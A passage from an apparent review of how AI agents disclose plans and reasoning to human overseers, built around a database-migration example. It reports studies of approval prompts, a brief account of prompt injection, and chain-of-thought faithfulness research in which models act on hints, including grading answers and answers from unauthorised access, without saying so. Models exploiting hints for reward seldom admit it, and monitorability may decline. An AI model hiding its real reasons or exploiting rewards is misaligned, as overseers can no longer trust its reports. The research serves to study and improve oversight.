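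The agent can also stop and ask the overseer for help. Magentic-UI is instructed to ask only after its other agents have done their best. Some participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when their request was vague, such as what their budget was before it recommended restaurants. Two preferred to get several questions at once so the agent would interrupt them less.

Mozannar and colleagues estimated the value of human help by testing an agent on 162 benchmark questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, with a language model playing the user. The agent, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly by itself. It answered 51.9% correctly when the simulated user ran on the same model but had notes on how to solve each problem, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no notes but ran on a stronger model. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks with the first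 simulated user and 4.3% with the second.

Questions can't account for all of this gain. The simulated user also commented on the plan before work began and sometimes gave away the solution. When the simulated user had notes, it also supplied an answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent failed to produce one. Mozannar and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, since a real user can step in at any time. That would be true of a user who knew what was in the notes and was paying attention, but an engineer who has turned to other work may be slower and less helpful.

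### Text, graphics, sound and speech

Plans and questions usually appear as text, but an agent can also use pictures, sounds, speech or vibration. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, offer a way of comparing the options. They place each message in a *design space* with three dimensions:

- Transparency is what the message reveals: the agent's current state, its reasoning, or its planned actions and their predicted outcomes.
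- Task abstraction is the scale of the matter. It can be operational (an immediate action), tactical (a short sequence of actions) or strategic (the overall goal).
- Modality is the sense the message uses, mainly sight, hearing or touch.

Three values on each dimension give 27 combinations, and Li and colleagues illustrate three. A delivery drone beeps as it descends into a garden to signal its current state and immediate action. When an industrial robot is ready to drill, it makes a worker's wearable device vibrate, because a vibration is private and works in a noisy factory. A car projects two routes to the airport onto the road, with the time and cost of each, so the driver can choose between them before setting off.

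Li and colleagues' transparency dimension resembles the SAT model, but it puts planned actions with forecasts at its third level, whereas the SAT model puts plans with goals at level 1. Their main addition is to make designers consider a message's scale and channel as well as its content. For the migration, "billing goes offline in ten minutes" is operational, "large tables move after midnight" is tactical, and "customers must be able to pay throughout" is strategic. An engineer could read a screen full of accurate operational messages and still not learn that the agent had misunderstood the strategic goal.

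Each channel has weaknesses. Text can convey a reason or an exception precisely, and the engineer can reread it, but she has to be looking at the screen. A diagram shows more clearly than a paragraph which tables depend on billing, but it may become unreadable with all 300 tables. A sound reaches her while she is looking elsewhere, but it can be irritating, and background noise may drown it out. Speech can both alert her and explain why, but she can't skim it, and a long spoken plan would be hard to compare with the previous version.

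Li and colleagues recommend combining channels in sequence, with a noticeable signal first and the details afterwards. The agent could play a short tone before it takes billing offline, then show the reason and expected length of the outage on screen. If the tone played for each of the 300 tables, she would soon learn to ignore it. Accessibility also matters. One Magentic-UI participant preferred pictures but said text could be more helpful to people who are blind or have low vision.

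Li and colleagues' design space has no user data to support it, and its label for task abstraction, "when" to communicate, is a little misleading. An operational message usually has to arrive before an immediate action, but a strategic one could be useful at the start, in the middle or after a change of plan, so timing needs separate rules.

### What the agent must be able to report

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff et al., 2025), a framework from Meta, starts from what an agent should be able to do for its user and leaves the form of the display open, since a designer can add a box labelled "chance of success" that the agent may be unable to fill in reliably. The name stands for six capabilities: actuation (carrying out tasks), disambiguation, evaluation, personalization, transparency and safety. Each capability has tiers of increasing difficulty, and an agent must master the lower tiers to qualify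 for a higher one.

Agent transparency has three tiers. An agent with *algorithmic* transparency can show how its software works, including its code and the standing instructions to its language model. An agent with *verbalized* transparency can explain its actions and thinking in words or code the user understands. An agent with *mechanistic* transparency can expose what happens inside its components, such as which parts of a neural network contributed to a decision.

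These tiers classify explanations by source, while the SAT levels classify them by subject. "I am taking billing offline to stop anyone changing it while I copy it" is a verbalized explanation at SAT level 2, which covers reasoning. A record of neural activity during the same decision would also concern reasoning, but it would be mechanistic. The highest tier isn't necessarily the best one for an overseer with ten minutes to spare. The engineer could act on the sentence about billing at once, but she would probably need a specialist to interpret the neural activity.

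Progress reports come under evaluation, which has five tiers for the kind of judgement an agent can make:

1. It describes what has happened, for example that it has copied 180 tables.
2. It answers questions about this, such as which tables it has already taken offline.
3. It detects whether completed work has succeeded, so it would notice the garbled dates.
4. It predicts from the current state whether the whole task will succeed.
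5. It predicts whether a proposed action will help, and so could warn that taking billing offline would stop payments.

A progress bar needs only the first of these abilities, but people easily read it as evidence of the third. ADEPTS helps designers notice the difference before they promise more than the agent can do. Its highest tier of disambiguation also covers questions that arise during the work, such as when an airline's website is down and the agent has to ask which other airline the user would accept.

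D'Oro and colleagues propose ADEPTS but don't test whether agents in higher tiers serve people better. They acknowledge that the capabilities can conflict, since a design that performs tasks better may be harder to inspect.

### When approval becomes routine

An approval request gives the overseer a last chance to stop an action. Requests work well for a few important decisions but not for hundreds of small ones. If the migration involves copying, checking and deleting each of the 300 tables, and the agent asks before each of the 900 actions, the engineer would spend two and a half hours answering at ten seconds per request. She would probably start approving requests without reading them long before the end.

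Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests burden people, and that it is useless to refer a decision to someone who lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. If the agent asks only "Take invoices offline?", the engineer has little information to decide with unless she remembers what else reads that table. She would understand what she was agreeing to if the agent wrote "Payments will stop for about 40 minutes."

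To limit approval requests to consequential actions, Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button can have different effects, so a second language model judges whether each click needs approval.

In the migration, such a system could let all 300 checks through, ask about all 300 deletions, and have the second model judge the 300 copies. If that model referred ten copies to the engineer, she would get 310 requests, which would still take almost an hour to answer. The agent could combine the deletions into one request and ask only 11 times, but then she could overlook a table that she needs in a list of 300.

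Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to harm. A developer might reasonably label taking the billing table offline as reversible, because the agent can put it back online at any time, but the payments lost in the meantime may not be recoverable.

The people who tried Magentic-UI disagreed about when it should ask for approval. Half thought it needn't ask before adding something to a shopping basket, while two preferred it to ask more often than strictly necessary. Several wanted it to ask before making a payment. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves, but the approval screen also lets users check that the agent has understood them. A short note describing the change, with an undo button, might serve that purpose with less interruption. Four participants also wanted an option besides yes and no that let them say what to do instead.

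Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that experienced users rely less on step-by-step approval than newcomers and interrupt more often. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the same study, reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. If so, the agent initiates much of the steering in this product.

Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. All of this is self-reported by a company that sells the agent, and part of the argument compares different quantities. Capability measurements estimate how long a task would take a person, whereas Anthropic's usage data record how long the agent runs. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code is only one product and that its broader data on other companies' agents show individual actions but not the sequences they belong to.

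The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how good the oversight is. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, which would be excellent if those were exactly the turns that needed interrupting, and poor if 30% of turns needed it. To find out, researchers would have to count the mistakes in the turns that nobody interrupted.

Anthropic introduced an auto mode to reduce the burden of approval. It lets Claude Code proceed without constant requests and tries to block harmful actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because "confirmation fatigue is real". But he points out that it would still fail to prevent some harmful actions.

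Willison distinguishes accidents, such as clearing a production database, from *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Prompt injection worries him more. Reviewing a plan gives limited protection against it, because the agent may find the hidden instructions on a web page after the overseer has approved a harmless plan. Magentic-UI adds restrictions that work even if the overseer doesn't notice an attack. It runs code and the browser in isolated containers, and it lets the overseer set a list of permitted websites, so that the agent must ask before visiting any other.

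## Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

The reasons on the engineer's screen may not be the ones that led the agent to act. How likely this is depends on where the displayed reasons come from.

In the earlier example of choosing between a ground robot and a drone, the overseer's screen shows the same weights that the planner used. The ratings may be wrong and the display may be out of date, but nobody has to wonder whether the planner based its choice on something else.

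A language model has no such list of variables. It writes "I chose the drone because it is faster" the way it writes everything else, by predicting text. The sentence may describe what led to the choice, or it may just be a reason people usually give for choosing a drone. Researchers often overlook this. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems that *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed, 17 treated a model's written reasoning as a way to make the model interpretable.

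Some designs make a language model more like the planner. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 method in which the model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is therefore a true account of how the answer was produced. But the method doesn't suit open-ended work, and the language model still determines what goes into the program. If the model leaves out the requirement that billing stay online, the plan will be bad even though the program accurately shows how it was produced.

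### Four layers

With most language-model agents, up to three pieces of text separate the computation from the engineer:

- The *computation* is the arithmetic inside the model that determines its next word or command.
- The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text in which the model works through the problem before it answers or acts.
- The *summary* is a shorter version of the trace for the user.
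- The *explanation* is what the agent writes if somebody asks afterwards why it did something.

Suppose the agent has copied the orders table, garbled the dates and deleted the original. An old script in the project contains the comment "row counts are enough", which led the agent to skip a fuller check. The trace doesn't mention the comment and gives a different reason, that comparing every record would take too long. The engineer might respond by allowing more time, but the agent would still skip the check.

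The summary introduces the next error. The trace includes the line "some order dates look odd, but the counts match, so continue", but the summary leaves out this warning, the only one, and reads "Verified the orders table."

The next morning, she asks why the agent deleted the original. If it has only the summary, it may reply that it had checked the contents of the copy, although it had only counted rows. Even an agent that can reread its whole trace may pick the reason that sounds best and omit the odd dates. A perfect report of the trace would still leave out the comment in the old script, which the trace doesn't mention.

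OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning traces instead of the traces themselves, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). People also have trouble telling a trace from an explanation written afterwards. In an experiment reported in the paper, some participants saw a model's actual trace, and others saw an argument for its answer that a different model had written afterwards. Participants rated the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace.

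### The hint test

*Faithfulness* is how far a stated reason matches what produced the answer or action. Since nobody can yet read a large model's computation directly in most cases, researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and watching the result:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
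3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint or argues for C as if the professor had never come up.

The score counts only the cases in which the hint changed the answer:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, applied this test to two models with six kinds of hint: an opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, information about the grading system, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Someone reading Claude's trace would therefore not have learned about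 three-quarters of the hints that changed its answers.

The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed trace was not a sign of faithfulness. Training that rewarded good outcomes improved faithfulness a little before the gains levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

### Results from 2026

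Young ran a similar test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models were not reliably more faithful, but newer models did better than older ones in the two families where he could compare them.

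These percentages depend heavily on who does the marking. Young's main marker was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also used a second method that first searched for telltale words such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The rates for five kinds of hint were:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
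|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

If a trace mentions the professor but argues for C on other grounds, it passes the word search, but a judge may decide that it never gave the professor's opinion as a reason. There were no human labels to check either method against. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and different marking. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the kind of hint and how the traces are marked, so an overseer learns very little from a company that quotes one number for its agent.

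By the main marker, models were least open about their own earlier answers and other people's opinions. So if the engineer remarks at the start that matching row counts should be good enough, the agent may adopt her view and then justify it with technical arguments that don't mention her. She would read these as independent support for her own guess.

Young also compared the traces with the final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know, but that seems too strong. A model may leave the hint out of its answer because the question asked for a letter, not reasons. Whatever the cause, an overseer who sees only the final message will miss most of these acknowledgements.

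### Incomplete and misleading reasons

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test, which counts a trace as unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced the answer, confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace has to compress a computation spread across a whole network into a few paragraphs, so it will always omit something. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger reasoning budget, up to 90% of the time in some settings. A hint could also affect the answer through the written reasoning even if the text never mentioned it.

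This is a fair objection to calling every such trace deceptive, but if the trace omits the comment in the old script for lack of space, the engineer still won't know to delete it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. A migration agent might say yes when asked whether the orders table is safer to move than billing, and yes again when asked whether billing is safer to move than orders, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the model's answer. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

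### Why traces are still useful

A person can add 7 and 5 without writing anything down, but most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the research organisation METR, similarly treats a language model's reasoning trace as a scratchpad for work the model can't do without writing out steps. If a task needs the scratchpad, the important steps have to appear there in some form, whether or not the trace is meant to explain the model's reasoning.

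METR tested whether stated reasoning matches real reasoning by giving Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve, along with clues that gave the answer away. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others took several steps to work out, such as a calculation hidden in an email exchange. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

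This result uses a looser standard than the hint test. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The trace fails the hint test because the dream is a false account of where the calculation came from. It passes METR's test because it shows every step of the calculation, which is enough for a reader to detect that the model used the clue.

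METR therefore also measured *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can tell from the trace whether a model is doing something of interest, even if the trace is partly false. A second model, reading only the problem, the trace and the output, caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even with this accuracy, most alarms will be false when misbehaviour is rare enough. If 100 runs in 10,000 use a clue, the detector will flag about 99 of them and about 376 of the others, so only about one alarm in five will be genuine. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on clues at all.

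More recent models show a similar pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, simple hints that stated an answer and complex hints that required a calculation. All the models followed some simple hints without mentioning them, but how often they did so varied widely. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. For the models that did this least, the difference was only 3 points. With complex hints, the largest difference for any model was 5 points. Outsiders see a summary of a closed model's reasoning instead of the trace itself, so the summary could have left out some mentions of hints.

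Which tasks count as complex depends on the model. Most of the models needed the scratchpad to multiply numbers of several digits, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they may need it for fewer tasks. Dhoot and Hao found that models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to, but warn that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

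This suggests the trace will be most informative about the hard parts of the migration. An agent that has to order 300 tables with hundreds of dependencies will probably work through the problem in writing. Deleting a table because two numbers match is an easy decision, so the real reason may never appear in the trace.

An agent's stated plan can be useful even if the reasons given for it are false. If the agent states that it will keep the original tables until 14 October, the engineer can check on the 13th that they are still there. This check works whether the statement came from the agent's trace, a summary or a lucky guess. The engineer can use it to detect a departure from the plan, but not to tell whether the plan is bad.

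### Persuasive explanations

Even a faithful explanation can make people less careful. In the first RoboLeader experiment, a short reason reduced overreliance, but much of it returned when the age of the report was added. The risk is greater with language models because they can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

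Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation. They gave 125 high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups, difficult science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, of which four were right:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
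| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative, and that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so people who saw it judged just as accurately as those who saw both sides. The groups were also small, with 200 judgements in each, so a difference of 6.6 points in accuracy could easily be chance. Still, the two-sided version had the lowest rate of wrong acceptances, which matters most when the action is deleting a table.

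People's sense of having understood a trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, partly because most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing trace can therefore be a useful warning. Kim and colleagues similarly found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. A summary that tidies up a muddled trace may remove what would have made the engineer suspicious.

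An overseer who knows something the agent doesn't should be better protected. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education and experience, and a language model recommended whether to hire. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating for personality fit. They knew that the model lacked this rating, which carried more weight in the correct decision than either of the others. Participants chose before seeing the recommendation and could then change their choice.

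| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, without private knowledge | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, with private knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from private knowledge, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Showing the model's reasoning made people defer to it more, even though that reasoning could not have taken personality into account. They lost between a ninth and a sixth of the benefit of what they alone knew. Shortening the reasoning did not reliably prevent this loss. The loss is modest, but it affects the kind of knowledge that makes an overseer useful, such as the engineer's knowledge that customers pay at all hours.

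The participants could not tell the model about personality fit and ask it to revise its answer. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest studying systems that let people ask whether the AI has considered a factor they know about. If the engineer can add the missing fact and get a new plan, she no longer has to keep that fact in mind while weighing a fluent argument that omits it. It is unclear whether this would remove the effect.

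### The overseer's own reasons

People's accounts of their own reasoning have similar gaps, as the National Academies committee recognised. The hiring experiment resembles a hint test for humans, with the displayed reasoning as the hint. Comparing the groups was enough to show that it changed some people's decisions. Nobody asked the participants why they made their decisions, but a person who deferred to a fluent paragraph might well have cited the candidate's experience instead.

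People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. Time pressure may have kept some from editing its answers. An agent that asked these people how much they trusted it, and adjusted its behaviour to match, would have misjudged how much they relied on it.

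The four layers have rough human counterparts. Something moves the engineer to object, she forms an idea of why, she types a short version of it, and next week she gives her manager a fuller account. Suppose she says the orders table must stay online for the midnight billing run, but her real worry is that a migration once failed overnight while she was asleep. An agent that takes her stated reason literally will move the table at two in the morning, after the billing run but while she is asleep again.

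The agent can apply the logic of the hint test here by asking whether two o'clock would be all right, since the billing run will be over by then. If she still refuses, billing was not the whole reason. But the agent should not treat a doubtful reason as permission to ignore the instruction. She may be right that the table should stay online overnight even if she is wrong about when billing runs.

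### Checkable commitments and specific doubts

Humans and agents can both make their statements easier to check by being specific. If an agent says "I will delete no original before 14 October" instead of "I will be careful with your data", the user can check whether any original was deleted early. Similarly, an engineer can replace "be careful with billing" with "payments must never stop for more than a minute". The agent can then test a plan against that limit without knowing why she chose it.

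Somebody then has to compare the commitment with what happens. A simple program outside the agent could check each command against the list and block any deletion before the agreed date, however persuasive the agent's reasons for deleting early. The agent can also notice when the engineer's actions don't match her words. If she has said that orders must stay online and then takes the table offline herself, the agent should ask whether the rule has changed before relying on what she said or what she did.

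Evidence helps if people look at it. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support a claim. A link labelled "verification log" might reassure the engineer even if she doesn't open it. "Row counts match; I have not compared dates" is harder to misread because it includes what hasn't been checked.

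A specific doubt like this is also safer than a general statement of confidence, because language models are often overconfident when asked how sure they are, according to research cited by Palod and colleagues. The engineer can mark her own doubts too. If she writes "Keep orders online tonight. I think billing runs at midnight, but check the schedule", the agent can distinguish the instruction from the belief it should verify.

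## How disclosure adds to the human's workload

Even a specific, checkable message takes the engineer time to deal with. She can read a line on a screen when it suits her, but a question makes her stop what she is doing, decide, answer and find her place again. Most of the experiments on agent disclosure involved no such exchange, so their workload results cover only part of the work that two-way disclosure adds.

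### The steps in handling a message

Suppose the engineer is working on a budget when the migration agent sends her a message: "Invoices is next and will be offline for 40 minutes. Shall I go ahead?" She has to do six things:

1. Notice the message. She may miss a quiet signal, and a loud one will break her concentration even if the message turns out to be trivial.
2. Leave the budget. She may want to finish a column of figures first, and meanwhile the agent either waits or goes ahead without her.
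3. Read the message.
4. Judge it. She has to remember what else uses the invoices table, and may need to look it up, so a message of 14 words can take minutes.
5. Reply. A plain "yes" takes one click, but she has to type "yes, but not before six, because accounts are still working".
6. Resume the budget, which means remembering which column she was adding up.

If the agent had only displayed the line "Invoices goes offline at 18:00", she could have read it between columns. She would have had nothing to answer and little trouble resuming, because she chose when to stop. Two-way disclosure requires her to answer and makes resuming harder. It also adds work when she starts the exchange. If she tells the agent to keep billing online, she has to word the instruction and then check the revised plan.

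People don't always take these steps promptly, or at all. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2003 experiment in which people guided a robot through a congested area, and the person and robot could question each other. Most participants answered the robot's questions, though some finished what they were doing first. None asked the robot anything, because they thought they could tell how it was doing by watching it. That saved them effort, but some had mistaken ideas about how the robot worked.

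### How messages add up

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent sends the engineer a message every two minutes, and each takes her 15 seconds to read and answer. If *n* agents each send a message every *T* seconds, and each message takes *t* seconds, the share of her time they use is

share = *n* × *t* / *T*

One agent takes 15 of every 120 seconds, or 12.5% of her time. Eight agents take all of it, even if switching between them takes no time. If she also needs 10 seconds after each message to resume what she was doing, each agent takes about 21% of her time. Four agents then leave her with a sixth of her time, and five need more than she has.

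Trouble starts well before her time runs out, because messages don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and take 15 seconds each, queueing theory gives the average time a message waits before she gets to it, where ρ is the share of her time already in use:

wait = ρ × *t* / (2 × (1 − ρ))

With four agents, ρ is 0.5 and a message waits 7.5 seconds on average. With seven, ρ is 0.875 and the average wait is 52.5 seconds, seven times as long. With that wait, an agent that asks about billing and gives her 30 seconds to object would often act before she had read the question.

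These rates are plausible. In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. If an agent stopped after every 45 seconds of work and each stop took 15 seconds of the user's attention, it would take up a quarter of her time. Three such agents would take up three-quarters, and people in the Magentic-UI trial ran three tasks at once. Real agents stop less regularly, and a user could do other things during a long stretch.

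By the arithmetic, two agents are twice the work of one. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether attending to two at once is harder even when the amount of work stays the same, in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*. Twelve undergraduates worked with two simulated agents. One recommended unmanned vehicles for a mission, and the other kept a ship on its planned path while the student watched for abnormal readings. The students dealt with one agent at a time in some sessions and monitored two together in others, with the same number of tasks in each case.

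The students' workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire rose from 39.8 out of 100 with one agent at a time to 48.3 with two at once. They also rated their situation awareness lower and reported more trouble keeping track of what the agents were doing. Since they had no extra tasks, the increase in workload must have come from dividing their attention. Workload was also slightly higher with different kinds of agent, averaging 45.4, than with agents of the same kind, averaging 42.7. When two agents ran at once, situation awareness was also lower if they were of different kinds. An engineer who oversees a migration agent and a testing agent has to keep two sets of rules in mind, so she may find them harder to follow than two migration agents.

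The experiment had a small sample of twelve students, and none of them worked with more than two agents. It can't show whether a third agent would add as much to the workload as the second, or whether people would stop watching one of them.

### A robot that asks questions

Few experiments have measured the burden on people when an agent asks them about their reasoning. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, did so with 40 people, whose average age was 21. A simulated robot searched a building while the participant watched the street outside on another screen. Whenever a person or vehicle appeared, the participant had to press the matching button, such as the one for a dangerous person or an intruder. Failing to press any button within six seconds counted as a miss.

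Every participant worked with four versions of the robot, for about six minutes each. Two versions only displayed information. At each event, the other two also asked whether the participant's current priority was keeping information flowing or keeping the robot safe, and the participant answered by clicking on the robot's screen.

| | Robot displays information | Robot also asks questions |
|---|---|---|
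| Correct identifications, out of 28 | 26.94 | 26.49 |
| Misses | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Rated workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| Likeability, from 1 to 5 | 3.14 | 3.33 |
| Perceived intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.91 |

People had about one extra miss in every three sessions when the robot asked questions. They did not press the wrong button significantly more often, which suggests that they ran out of time rather than being confused about what they saw. Their workload ratings hardly changed, and they liked the robot better and thought it more intelligent.

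The effects were small. Using omega squared, Lakhmani estimates that the experimental change explained 3% of the variation in misses, 6% in likeability and 8% in perceived intelligence. For correct identifications, the dissertation gives 6% in the results and 4% in the discussion.

The averages combine two types of display, and the robot's questions affected performance with only one of them. Half of the displays showed only the robot's own goals, reasons and forecasts. People did best with these displays and no questions, making 27.30 correct identifications. Questions reduced that to 26.28 and roughly doubled the misses, from 0.58 to 1.25. The other displays also showed what the robot believed about the participant's goals and reasons. With these, questions made no difference, but people made slightly fewer correct identifications even without questions, at 26.58. Lakhmani suggests that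 the additional panel was itself a burden, like the *communication overhead* of human teams, which is the time and effort that members spend exchanging information.

The questions did not improve participants' situation awareness or their trust in the robot. But the simulation followed a script, so participants' answers could not help the team keep intruders out. The experiment therefore measured the effort of answering but not how useful the answers could be. By contrast, the engineer's sentence about billing would change what the migration agent does next.

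Some of the added workload may also have come from the form of the question, because participants had to look away from the street to click on the other monitor. According to psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory of attention, two tasks interfere more if they use the same sense or the same kind of response. Lakhmani expected spoken answers to interfere less but did not test them.

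### Letting the agent have the last word

An exchange can also continue after the human answers. Wright and her colleagues studied this with a similar simulated robot and 32 people aged 18 to 26. When someone entered the area, the robot gave its assessment of them and asked whether it was accurate, and the participant confirmed or corrected it. The exchange ended there in the *directive* style, but in the *non-directive* style the robot then reviewed the answer and said whether it agreed.

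Each participant used one style and completed two sessions, one in light traffic, with something to identify about every ten seconds, and one in heavy traffic, with something to identify about every five seconds. The abstract of the Army report mistakenly reverses this design, describing each participant as using both styles. The report's methods section and the abstract of the journal version by Wright, Lakhmani and Chen both describe the style as differing between participants.

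Traffic affected performance more than style did. Correct identifications of armed people fell from 88% in light traffic to 77% in heavy traffic among participants whose robot had the last word, and from 93% to 86% among the others. Neither style nor traffic affected how often participants gave the robot a correct answer.

The robot's style mattered mainly when the other task was hard. In heavy traffic, participants took 6.0 seconds to identify an armed person if the robot had the last word and 4.0 seconds if it did not. In light traffic, the times were almost the same. Style made little difference to identifying suspicious vehicles, which participants could recognise at a glance by type and colour. Participants needed several looks to identify people on foot, and they identified 59% of them with the non-directive robot and 73% with the directive one.

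That gap of 14 points could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Wright and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few participants for reliable tests on this task, so they judged the results by the size of the differences. The gap in response times to armed people is statistically stronger, but it is one of many comparisons. The results suggest that a longer exchange harms performance on a demanding second task, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

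Participants again rated their workload about the same, at 51.6 with the non-directive robot and 53.0 with the directive one. But eye tracking showed that people with the non-directive robot had longer blinks and, in heavy traffic, looked at more separate points on the screen, which Wright and colleagues interpret as higher workload. Long blinks can also indicate drowsiness, however, and participants had to look at the screen more because the robot's last reply appeared there.

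Wright and colleagues suggest that the robot's feedback made people feel more competent, and that this hid the additional effort from them. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin because the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own performance on the NASA-TLX.

### Why workload ratings can stay flat

In both experiments with robots that asked questions, something got worse while the workload ratings stayed level. This can happen because the ratings measure how demanding a whole session felt. If a session normally feels like 44 out of 100, and the agent's questions raise that to 80 for a tenth of the time, someone who averaged her experience perfectly would report 47.6. In Lakhmani's experiment, ratings of the same robot typically differed between people by 16 to 19 points, so a rise of under four points would be hard to detect. But she could still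 miss an intruder during that tenth of the session.

People also protect themselves from overload by doing some of their work less carefully. If the engineer is already working as hard as she is willing to, another question will make her check the budget less carefully rather than work harder, and she can truthfully rate her workload the same as before.

Performance on a second task can reveal this loss, because it shows how much attention the agent leaves people for other things. This works only if the second task is hard enough. Lakhmani's participants identified about 95% of events correctly, so their scores had little room to reflect smaller differences between the robots. People may also protect one task at the expense of the other. The engineer might finish the budget without an error but answer the agent carelessly, so a researcher has to record performance on both tasks.

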